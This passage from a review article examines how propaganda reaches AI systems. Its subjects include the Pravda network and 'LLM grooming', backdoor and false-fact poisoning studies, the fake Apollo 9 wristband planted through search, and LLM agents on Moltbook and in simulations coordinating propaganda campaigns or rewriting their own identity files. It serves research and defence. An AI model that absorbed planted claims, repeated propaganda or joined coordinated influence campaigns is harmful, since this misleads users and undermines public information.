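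The notice gave no evidence, so the agents that changed their answers were trusting the platform, which works well if the platform is right. Yu and colleagues tested only accurate notices, but a mistaken or dishonest one might suppress a true claim just as effectively, and anyone able to imitate the notices could use them for propaganda.

General instructions may work better than their reminder suggests. In *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively*, Naen Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced collective false memories by an average of 74.4 per cent, using a mixture of prompts and additional training. One prompt was an instruction to scrutinise where information came from. The average includes the training, so it doesn't show how well the prompts worked on their own. The revised version of *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* also reports that false answers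 spread less when agents were prompted to verify what they shared, or when a supervising agent monitored the conversation.

Another option is to check information before an agent saves it. Seo and colleagues had a language model inspect each new memory for bias, and it caught 82.1 per cent of the planted opinions while wrongly flagging 5.6 per cent of neutral comments. It caught nearly all the planted opinions about public figures but only 63.0 per cent of those about politics. Such a filter looks for slanted opinions, so it would probably let through a plain statement that Xiaomi released the Rowan in 2022. To catch that, the system would need to record where each article got its information, so an agent could see that three pages about a wristband all came from the same source.

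## Campaigns aimed at public AI systems

Researchers can control who publishes on a simulated web and which pages a search can return, but propagandists can't do this on the real web. Their pages compete with billions of others, and propagandists can't tell which pages a developer will collect for training or a chatbot will read. Even so, at least one large network of websites may be trying to influence AI models.

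### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of largely identical websites that automatically translate and republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and Telegram channels. According to the Odessa Journal, the French agency Viginum identified it in 2024. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a Latvian test of chatbots, notes that the network became noticeable after the European Union sanctioned the state outlets RT and Sputnik.

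Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports estimates by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The group counted 182 domains and subdomains in the Pravda network, which together published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. The sites were hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The group concluded that the intended readers were probably machines and called the practice LLM grooming. The term covers any attempt to publish content in bulk so that language models learn from it or retrieve it.

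Bad formatting is weak evidence of intent, because a careless operator who wanted human readers might build the same sites. McKenzie Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) also quotes a public statement by the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi does not say that Dougan runs Pravda, however, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

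### Absorbed in training or found by a search

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda claim because its developer trained it on Pravda articles or because it found one while answering. Public debate often confuses the two. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no response in the rest. They often cited Pravda articles directly, as Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, acknowledges. This suggests that they found the articles by searching. However, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the results as evidence that the articles had entered the training data.

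Several kinds of evidence could separate the two routes:

| Test | If the model absorbed the claim | If the model retrieved the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off web search | It still repeats the claim | It stops |
| Check the timing | The claim appears only in models trained after publication | The claim appears within hours or days |
| Remove the pages from search results | Little changes | The claim fades, unless other pages carry it |
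| Give the start of a distinctive sentence, with search off | It may supply the rest word for word | It can't, except by chance |

A chatbot's answer may come from a web page even if it includes no links. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without producing any citations. Most audits of public chatbots leave search switched on, so their results are better evidence about retrieval than about training.

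### State media in the training data

The best evidence that propaganda reaches models through training data concerns ordinary state media, not a campaign to groom models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or had approved for an official study app. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages with the same wording as the articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the match rate was as high as 24 per cent.

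Waight and colleagues report that only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would have kept most of this text.

To test its effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. For example, the original model described China as an autocracy, while a model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democratic country. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so.

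The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 had also seen relatively little Chinese, so the new articles made up a larger share of its Chinese text than they would in a commercial model's training data. Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same influence. They gave several models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web, so they had probably seen such text in training.

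The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who read both answers in the same language, judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers then tested models on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a particular language. In countries where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

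Differences between languages can have other causes. People who write in Chinese may hold different views for reasons unrelated to state media, and developers may tune a model more carefully in English. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state influence best explains all six. They think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional. Their results make it plausible that a government that has long controlled a language's press can influence a model, but not that a network of copied websites can do the same in a few years.

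### Why a fact is harder to plant than a trigger

Another experiment suggests that a propagandist may need very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training text included documents meant to teach each model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

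The trigger phrase in those 250 documents has almost no competition, because hardly any other text teaches the model how to respond to it. A false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with all the other text about the war in the training data, so Pravda may not have succeeded even though it publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Souly and colleagues studied only narrow triggered behaviours. They did not test whether those behaviours survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

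*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested whether false training text could change a model's answers about established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Small Qwen models were given additional training on statements about 52 subjects, with varying shares of false statements. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models came to prefer the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least nine-tenths were. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Nobody yet knows how many articles it would take to change a commercial model's answer about a well-established fact.

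If the share matters, data voids (topics with little reliable text) are a weakness in training too. Pravda supplies a tiny part of the text about the war, but it might supply much of the text about Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who never existed. Sadeghi writes that Russian state media reported Hansen's death in a missile strike in January 2025 and that several chatbots repeated the story. A model could learn such a story in training with little to contradict it, though few people would ever ask about the pilot.

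Successfully changing a fact in a model may not affect everything the model does with it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct comparisons between the true and false answers, the models preferred the false one at least 95.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran a game in which a fixed program picked a city based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Training on the false statements raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, compared with training on true ones.

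Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with three answers after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. The answers could repeat the claim without the false number, so an auditor who searched only for "183" would have missed much of the misinformation.

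An opinion may be easier to plant than a false factual claim, because no single piece of evidence refutes it. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a small, biased collection of text so that it took a particular stance whenever an ordinary concept, such as an ideology or a public figure, came up. No unusual trigger phrase was needed. But the researchers chose all the fine-tuning text, which a website owner normally cannot do.

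They also built an audit to detect such stances. It flags a topic when a model gives nearly the same answer however the question is worded, while other models answer differently. They tested it on five model families and twelve sensitive topics, and it found unusual positions on nine. A flag can't show whether the cause was propaganda, chance or a developer's choice. The audit could also miss propaganda that every model had absorbed from the same web pages.

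Developers can remove suspect text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects and the remaining text mostly gives the state's view. They cite NewsGuard's 2025 audit among their reasons, though it doesn't show whether the claims came from training. Filtering by topic catches copies of state material on unofficial sites, but it may also remove independent Russian writing on subjects where there is already little of it.

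Labelling propaganda in training data is a weaker option than removing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models could still absorb false claims from documents that began with a warning that the claims were false, though the warnings reduced the effect.

### Audits with very different answers

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat or cite propaganda range from a few per cent to about 70 per cent. Besides NewsGuard, whose later audits cover false claims in the news generally, four research groups have produced the main figures:

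- Alyukov and colleagues, who work at universities in Manchester and Bern, put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, or ISD, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages.
- GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on sites aligned with the Kremlin but had little or no mainstream coverage.
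- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. They carried out the study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga.

| Audit | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repeating a false claim spread by Pravda | 34% |
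| Alyukov and colleagues | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | almost 20% |
| GDI | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

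Much of this variation comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70 per cent of answers about data voids and 2 per cent of other answers. An audit that asked only about data voids would report 70 per cent, and one that used them for half its questions would report 36 per cent. If only one in fifty of the questions people ask concerns a data void, users would see false claims in about 3 per cent of answers. No audit can estimate this last figure without knowing what people ask, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

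Their own results show the same pattern. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to the ten questions about narrow claims, rather than the three about widely debunked ones. But three questions are too few to confirm the pattern, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

The wording of the questions also matters. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in a way meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The average therefore reflects how a chatbot responds to people trying to misuse it as well as to ordinary users. ISD found that questions biased in Russia's favour drew more citations of Russian state sources.

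In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested AI chatbots with 30 questions based on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, and *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they challenged the false claims more often than search engines did. These results are compatible with GDI's test two months later, in which chatbots did much worse, because a chatbot can find plenty of reporting on the shelling of a famous monastery but very little on a village that Russia falsely claims to have captured.

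NewsGuard's own figures don't show a clear trend. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate for ten leading chatbots rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of a little over 28 per cent for eleven chatbots in January 2026. The January audit used only ten false claims, so one or two unusually convincing ones could noticeably change the rate. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the March 2025 audit because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and because it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells data on false claims to AI companies.

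### Citing a source and endorsing it

A chatbot can read a propaganda site without using it, cite it to refute it, attribute a claim to it, or state the claim as fact. Audits that count links or repeated claims can put these very different answers in the same category. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda in the Manchester and Bern study, only four used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others included a warning, but about a third of them presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". That wording doesn't endorse the claim, but it makes an invented story seem more credible than it is.

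GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Some answers reported no evidence of it, some reported a Russian claim with a warning about it, some reported the claim without comment, and some stated it as fact. People who ask the same question may therefore get either a sound answer or propaganda.

Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent. That is about 34 and 20 per cent of all answers on contested or false claims, much lower than the headline rate of 70 per cent but still high. How a model uses a page evidently matters as much as whether it opens it. Claude opened more pages from Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did, but it flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral.

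In the Latvian study, the answers that cited hostile-state sources were generally factual. A voter who wants to know what Russia's foreign ministry said about the election may well need a link to the ministry. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants rarely identified such sources as belonging to a state. Naming the owner beside each link would be a simple remedy that doesn't require anyone to decide which claims are true. The label may not persuade every reader, and a campaign can avoid it by publishing through sites with no visible owner.

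### Grooming, data voids or the search language

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of gaps in reliable information, called data voids, not because anyone has successfully groomed them. ISD's researchers agree, according to the news site Riddle. But a data void can be part of a campaign, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Someone who invents a dead pilot, for example, creates a void because reliable outlets have no reason to write about the pilot until the story spreads.

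The data void explanation casts doubt on the value of publishing many copies. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, a single planted page was usually enough to mislead a small model when nothing contradicted it. If real chatbots behave similarly, most of Pravda's millions of copies may add little on obscure topics, and on well-covered topics they have to compete with better sources.

Neither grooming nor data voids explain the Latvian results well. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas data voids would make them more common on poorly documented ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the assistants choose sources in each language. A search in Russian returns Russian-language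 pages, and the Russian state owns or influences many of the largest outlets. The problem extends beyond Latvia, as Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election cited hostile-state sources 20.9 per cent of the time. Latvia's own Russian-language media seem to make it worse there.

The share of answers citing these sources did not increase before the Latvian election, which is evidence against a late surge of interference but doesn't rule out a campaign that published at a constant rate. Riddle reports that language made little difference in ISD's audit, which covered English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The audit didn't test Russian, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Latvian study.

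If a chatbot's answers about Moscow are friendlier in Russian, the cause could be Russian pages in its search results or Russian state media in its training data, as Waight and colleagues argue for Chinese. Counting links detects only the first cause. To find the second, a researcher would have to repeat the questions with search switched off.

### Blocking known sites

An exclusion list blocks certain sites from a chatbot's search. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude with 34 matched questions. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the questions without the list and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims. It agreed on 10 of the 34 questions in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

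NewsGuard saw something similar outside the laboratory. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same claims, citing other unreliable Russian sites. Pravda copies its articles from elsewhere, so blocking the copies leaves the originals online. Its operators also keep adding new domains.

Lists should work better against the problem in the Latvian study, where most of the sources were openly state-run and had well-known addresses. Legal lists of such sites already exist, but AI companies don't always apply them. Many of the Russian sources in ISD's audit were under EU sanctions, and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* described the same problem in July 2026. However, blocking these sites entirely would make it harder for a chatbot to report accurately what the Russian government says.

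### A wristband with quantum sensors

Companies have the same opportunity as governments. On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider had made up a fitness wristband called the Apollo 9 and got chatbots to recommend it. This was an abuse of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping online content so that AI models retrieve and recommend it. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, but the insider used software to publish more than ten fake articles, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) quotes a chatbot that described the wristband as having "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors".

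The timing suggests that the chatbots retrieved the fake reviews while answering users, although news reports called this data poisoning, a term that usually refers to training. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), the insider needed only hours to invent the wristband and spread fake reviews of it. A popular chatbot soon recommended it, and several were doing so three days later. A developer is unlikely to have collected the reviews, trained a new model on them and released it in that time.

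The case resembles Yu and colleagues' invented Xiaomi wristband, but it involved real chatbots and the real web. The test was easy for the attacker in one respect, because a person who asks for a good wristband has no particular product in mind and so has no reason to ask whether the Apollo 9 exists. Its absurd specifications, however, should have revealed that it was fake. CCTV chose the case to make a point on a consumer-rights programme, and a single demonstration can't show how often such attempts fail.

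After the broadcast, chatbots correctly described the Apollo 9 as a fake, according to a blog post by aritang. This was probably because news coverage had filled the data void, so a search for the name now returned the exposé. The coverage protected people only from that one product. The day after the broadcast, aritang writes, someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili used the same method to promote a different invented product, and the chatbots recommended that one too.

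Filling data voids therefore works best after somebody has noticed a claim, and even then it doesn't always work. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published articles on those claims. To work, a fact-check has to appear in the model's search results, and the model has to rely on it over other pages. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill voids in advance. That could help with a neglected region or an approaching election, but journalists can't write about a fictitious product or pilot before somebody invents it.

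They also suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query has few reliable results, so that the chatbot takes the lack of coverage into account. This could help with invented claims too. Claude showed this caution in one answer about Volnoye, saying that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. The same caution would have kept the Apollo 9 out of shopping recommendations, but it would also count against a small company whose real wristband no independent reviewer has tested yet.

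## Communities of AI agents, observed and simulated

On a social network for AI agents, the agents read one another's posts on a schedule, so a claim could reach thousands of them without any person asking about it. A campaign aimed at a public chatbot, by contrast, reaches people only when someone asks a relevant question. Whether the agents adopt the claims they read is harder to establish. The evidence comes from one real network and several simulated ones.

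### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. It now belongs to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which announced the purchase on 10 March and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press report *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. An owner creates an agent and tells it to join Moltbook.

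Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the software wakes an agent every four hours or more. The agent browses the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the site's security risks, adds that each agent works from text files written by its owner. SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md set out its personality, beliefs and posting habits, and MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next.

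Propaganda stays with an agent after a visit only if the agent saves it in a file. Some agents can also edit SOUL.md, the file that defines them. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents with this permission have drifted in personality and sometimes become hostile.

### How much of it was people

Soon after Moltbook launched, the security company Wiz found its database unprotected. According to Ning Li, the database contained about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and anyone who accessed it could post as any agent. Moltbook fixed the flaw and later added a test meant to keep people out, but 10a Labs found that a person could still pass it by hand or with a language model's help.

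Ning Li tried to use timing to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent left to its routine should post at fairly regular intervals, and less regularly if its owner prompts it. The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning Li classed the 15.3 per cent with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent with a value above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were in between. None of the six most famous episodes on the site, including an invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

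After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent were irregular posters, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular posters have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

The timing test probably exaggerates human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random tenth of its visits would have a coefficient of variation of 0.95, even if nobody prompted it. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Spam programs also post irregularly. 10a Labs recorded two campaigns that posted in bursts, at one point about 5,000 times in a minute, which is too fast for a person to type.

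The distinction also matters less for propaganda, because an owner can write a political cause into SOUL.md and never touch the agent again. The agent would then post on a perfectly regular schedule, and every post would still serve its owner's purpose.

### Political propaganda in 673,127 posts

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, analysed a copy of Moltbook's data from 5 March, which held 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by 93,713 agents in 4,662 communities. They used GPT-4o-mini to label whether each post was political and, separately, whether it was propaganda. A post counted as propaganda if it used recognisable rhetorical techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, in a deliberate attempt to influence a group's attitudes or behaviour.

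Two experts independently labelled 800 of the posts. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.64 and 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was close to their agreement with each other.

| Label | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Propaganda of any kind | 6.3% |
| Political | 2.5% |
| Political propaganda | 1.0% (7,012 posts) |

Political propaganda was therefore rare, but it made up 42 per cent of the political posts. The 1 per cent figure is uncertain because the category is small. If the model missed political propaganda in only 1 per cent of the other posts, the true total would be nearly double the reported one. The definition also excludes propaganda that consists of selected facts in neutral wording. The model's input doesn't show who wrote a post or why, so its judgement of whether the attempt was deliberate is a guess based on the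 text.

Five communities held 70 per cent of the political propaganda. The largest share, 56 per cent of the total, was in the main forum, m/general, but that forum also had 62 per cent of all posts, so propaganda was slightly less common there than elsewhere. It was most concentrated in small communities, making up 82 per cent of posts in 26elections and 68 per cent in gotv (presumably "get out the vote").

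Authorship was even more concentrated. Only 1,402 agents posted any political propaganda. Ten of them wrote 24 per cent of it, and a hundred wrote 61 per cent. The most prolific agents resemble the superspreaders researchers have found on human networks, but this concentration may not be specific to propaganda. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, examined more than 4 million posts and found that activity of every kind was heavily concentrated, much as in human communities. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by a single account in 15 days.

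Of the 347 propagandist agents that posted several times in a single community, only 71 mostly restated the same narrative. Of the 239 that posted in more than one community, only 17 carried a narrative from one to another.

### Publishing, exposure and adoption

In the data, 465,841 posts (69 per cent) had no comments, which shows why a count of posts can't measure how far propaganda has spread. A post is published once it is on the site. An agent is exposed to the post when the software puts its text into the agent's prompt. The agent adopts a claim in the post if it later repeats the claim, gives it as a private answer or acts on it.

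Moltbook's public data record publication well but exposure and adoption badly. Suppose an agent posts that a bridge is unsafe, and nobody comments. The public record would be the same whether no agent loaded the post, or 200 did and 20 of them saved the warning in their memory files to steer their owners away from the bridge later. A comment proves exposure but not adoption, since the agent may have written it to disagree.

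Jose and colleagues found that political propaganda drew about eight comments per post, against seven for posts that were neither political nor propaganda. These averages appear to cover only posts with comments in the data, because dividing the 879,606 comments by the 122,764 posts that had any gives 7.2. They don't show whether propaganda was more or less likely to get no comments.

The comments give little sign of amplification. Of those under political propaganda, 69 per cent were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6 per cent were also political propaganda. That second share was 4.7 per cent under political posts that were not propaganda and 2.1 per cent under ordinary posts. Much of the gap between propaganda and ordinary posts therefore probably comes from the subject, since political posts invite political replies. The label also doesn't record which side a comment took, so some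 of the propaganda replies may have supported the opposing cause.

### Whether Moltbook agents change one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for adoption more directly. They used embeddings to measure how similar an agent's posts were to each post it commented on, comparing its 20 posts before the comment with its 20 after. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to the post than its earlier ones. On average they were not, and the changes were much like those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

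Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block moved toward the posts that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. It didn't, and shuffling the scores at random gave nearly the same result. They conclude that the agents interact without influencing one another, and that what an agent writes depends on its model or its initial prompt.

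This is good evidence against a general drift toward whatever agents read, but the test could easily miss a single adopted claim. Suppose an agent's posts usually have a similarity of 0.2 to the post about the bridge, and after reading it the agent repeats the warning once, in a post with a similarity of 0.8. The average over 20 posts rises only from 0.2 to 0.23. The test also covers only posts that an agent commented on, and agents don't comment on most of what they read.

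Long conversations, in which agents might persuade one another through persistence, are rare on the site. Ning Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. In the few longer threads that a person had probably started, the content traits Li tracked faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies, so about 30 per cent remained after one reply.

All of this evidence is observational, with no control group. If agents that read a propaganda post later agree with it, they may have agreed beforehand, or the same news story may have prompted both the post and their agreement. The data also lack a matching human community, which *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* calls its most important gap, because patterns that look specific to agents might appear in any online discussion of the same events.

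### Ten operators and a hashtag

A simulation can include a control group. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a team led from the University of Southern California (USC) built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

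The researchers compared three levels of coordination. At the lowest, the operators knew only their goal. At the next, they also knew who their teammates were. At the highest, they met privately every five steps to review how their posts had performed and propose tactics, which another agent merged into a shared plan. Each version ran three times for 50 steps.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared plan |
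|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (about 0.62 for ordinary agents) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

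Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as planning together. The first column shows that even before operators knew who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their re-shares went to one another, compared with about 18 per cent if they had picked accounts at random. A shared goal and hashtag were apparently enough for them to find each other.

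The university announced the study under the headline *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns Without Human Direction* (Ballon, 2026). Nobody chose the operators' posts or re-shares during a run, but people had picked the candidate, the hashtag, the goal and the team, and had designed the meetings for the third version. The paper states that the operators received no explicit coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the prompt about teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase between the first two columns may therefore come from telling the operators to cooperate rather than from telling them who was on their team.

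Coordination had a smaller effect on the audience than on the operators. Ordinary agents still wrote about one comment for every three operator posts, and the audience became no more diverse. The hashtag's share of original posts rose from 42 to 54 per cent, but this could be chance because the share varied so much between runs at the lowest level (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points). More than 80 per cent of sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag within ten exposures, while opponents took longer. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that using a hashtag is not the same as endorsing the campaign, and they did not ask any agent whom it supported. Ballon reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

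### Eighty sources among 200 agents

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked opinions in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They gave 200 agents profiles from Reddit users, including each user's initial stance on a topic and how much that stance had varied. They then added 80 propaganda sources that argued against the initial majority, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds. A language model labelled the stance of every post, so the results concern public statements.

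| Topic | Position the sources argued | Share holding it without sources | Share holding it with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. But in their own results without sources, 89.4 per cent of the agents ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5 per cent in favour of feminism, so the larger majority was the easier one to move. The model's training may explain more of the differences. A language model will readily criticise capitalism, but it may tend not to argue against feminism, whatever profile it is given.

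On abortion, five or 20 sources had no detectable effect, but 40, a sixth of all the agents, did. Another test suggests that the effect depends on how many agents see the sources' posts, although the first result looks like a threshold for a committed minority. With a single source among 50 agents, opposition rose from 10.4 per cent when no agent could see its posts to 23.4 per cent when half could and 42.9 per cent when all could. One source that every agent could read was more effective than 80 that competed with 200 other agents for space, much as the averaging rules predict for a hub.

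The researchers also removed the 80 sources partway through. When they did this at round 10, opposition to abortion ended only one percentage point above the level without sources, compared with 5.5 points when they did it at round 30. The agents replied to recent posts, so the sources' posts should soon have dropped out of view. The remaining effect probably came from converted agents that kept persuading one another, a form of write-back that doesn't depend on old articles staying online.

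He and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. They checked that the profiles made agents' stances evolve more like those of the real Reddit users, but the users' histories don't show how the same people would respond to 80 tireless opponents.

### Direct and relayed persuasion

In the USC and Reddit-based simulations, it is hard to tell whether an agent changed its view because of a source or because of another agent that relayed the source's message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Salesforce, separates the two effects by logging every post each agent saw and how the post reached it.

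The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, five networks of 18 to 42 members copied from Twitter, and 55 policy statements. In half of the 4,400 runs, one persuader argued for the statement from the most-followed position. The other half added a second persuader that argued against it. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked each non-persuader agent a seven-point question about the statement and calculated its belief, from 0 to 1, from the probabilities the model assigned to the seven options. For example, an agent split evenly between the fifth and sixth options has a belief of 0.75.

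They then estimated how much an agent's belief changed in the next round for each additional post it had seen. An exposure is direct if the post is by the persuader, and relayed if an ordinary agent that currently leans the same way as the persuader passed on the persuader's content. The table gives the results with two persuaders, in percentage points of belief per exposure.

| Model | Direct, for | Direct, against | Relayed, for | Relayed, against |
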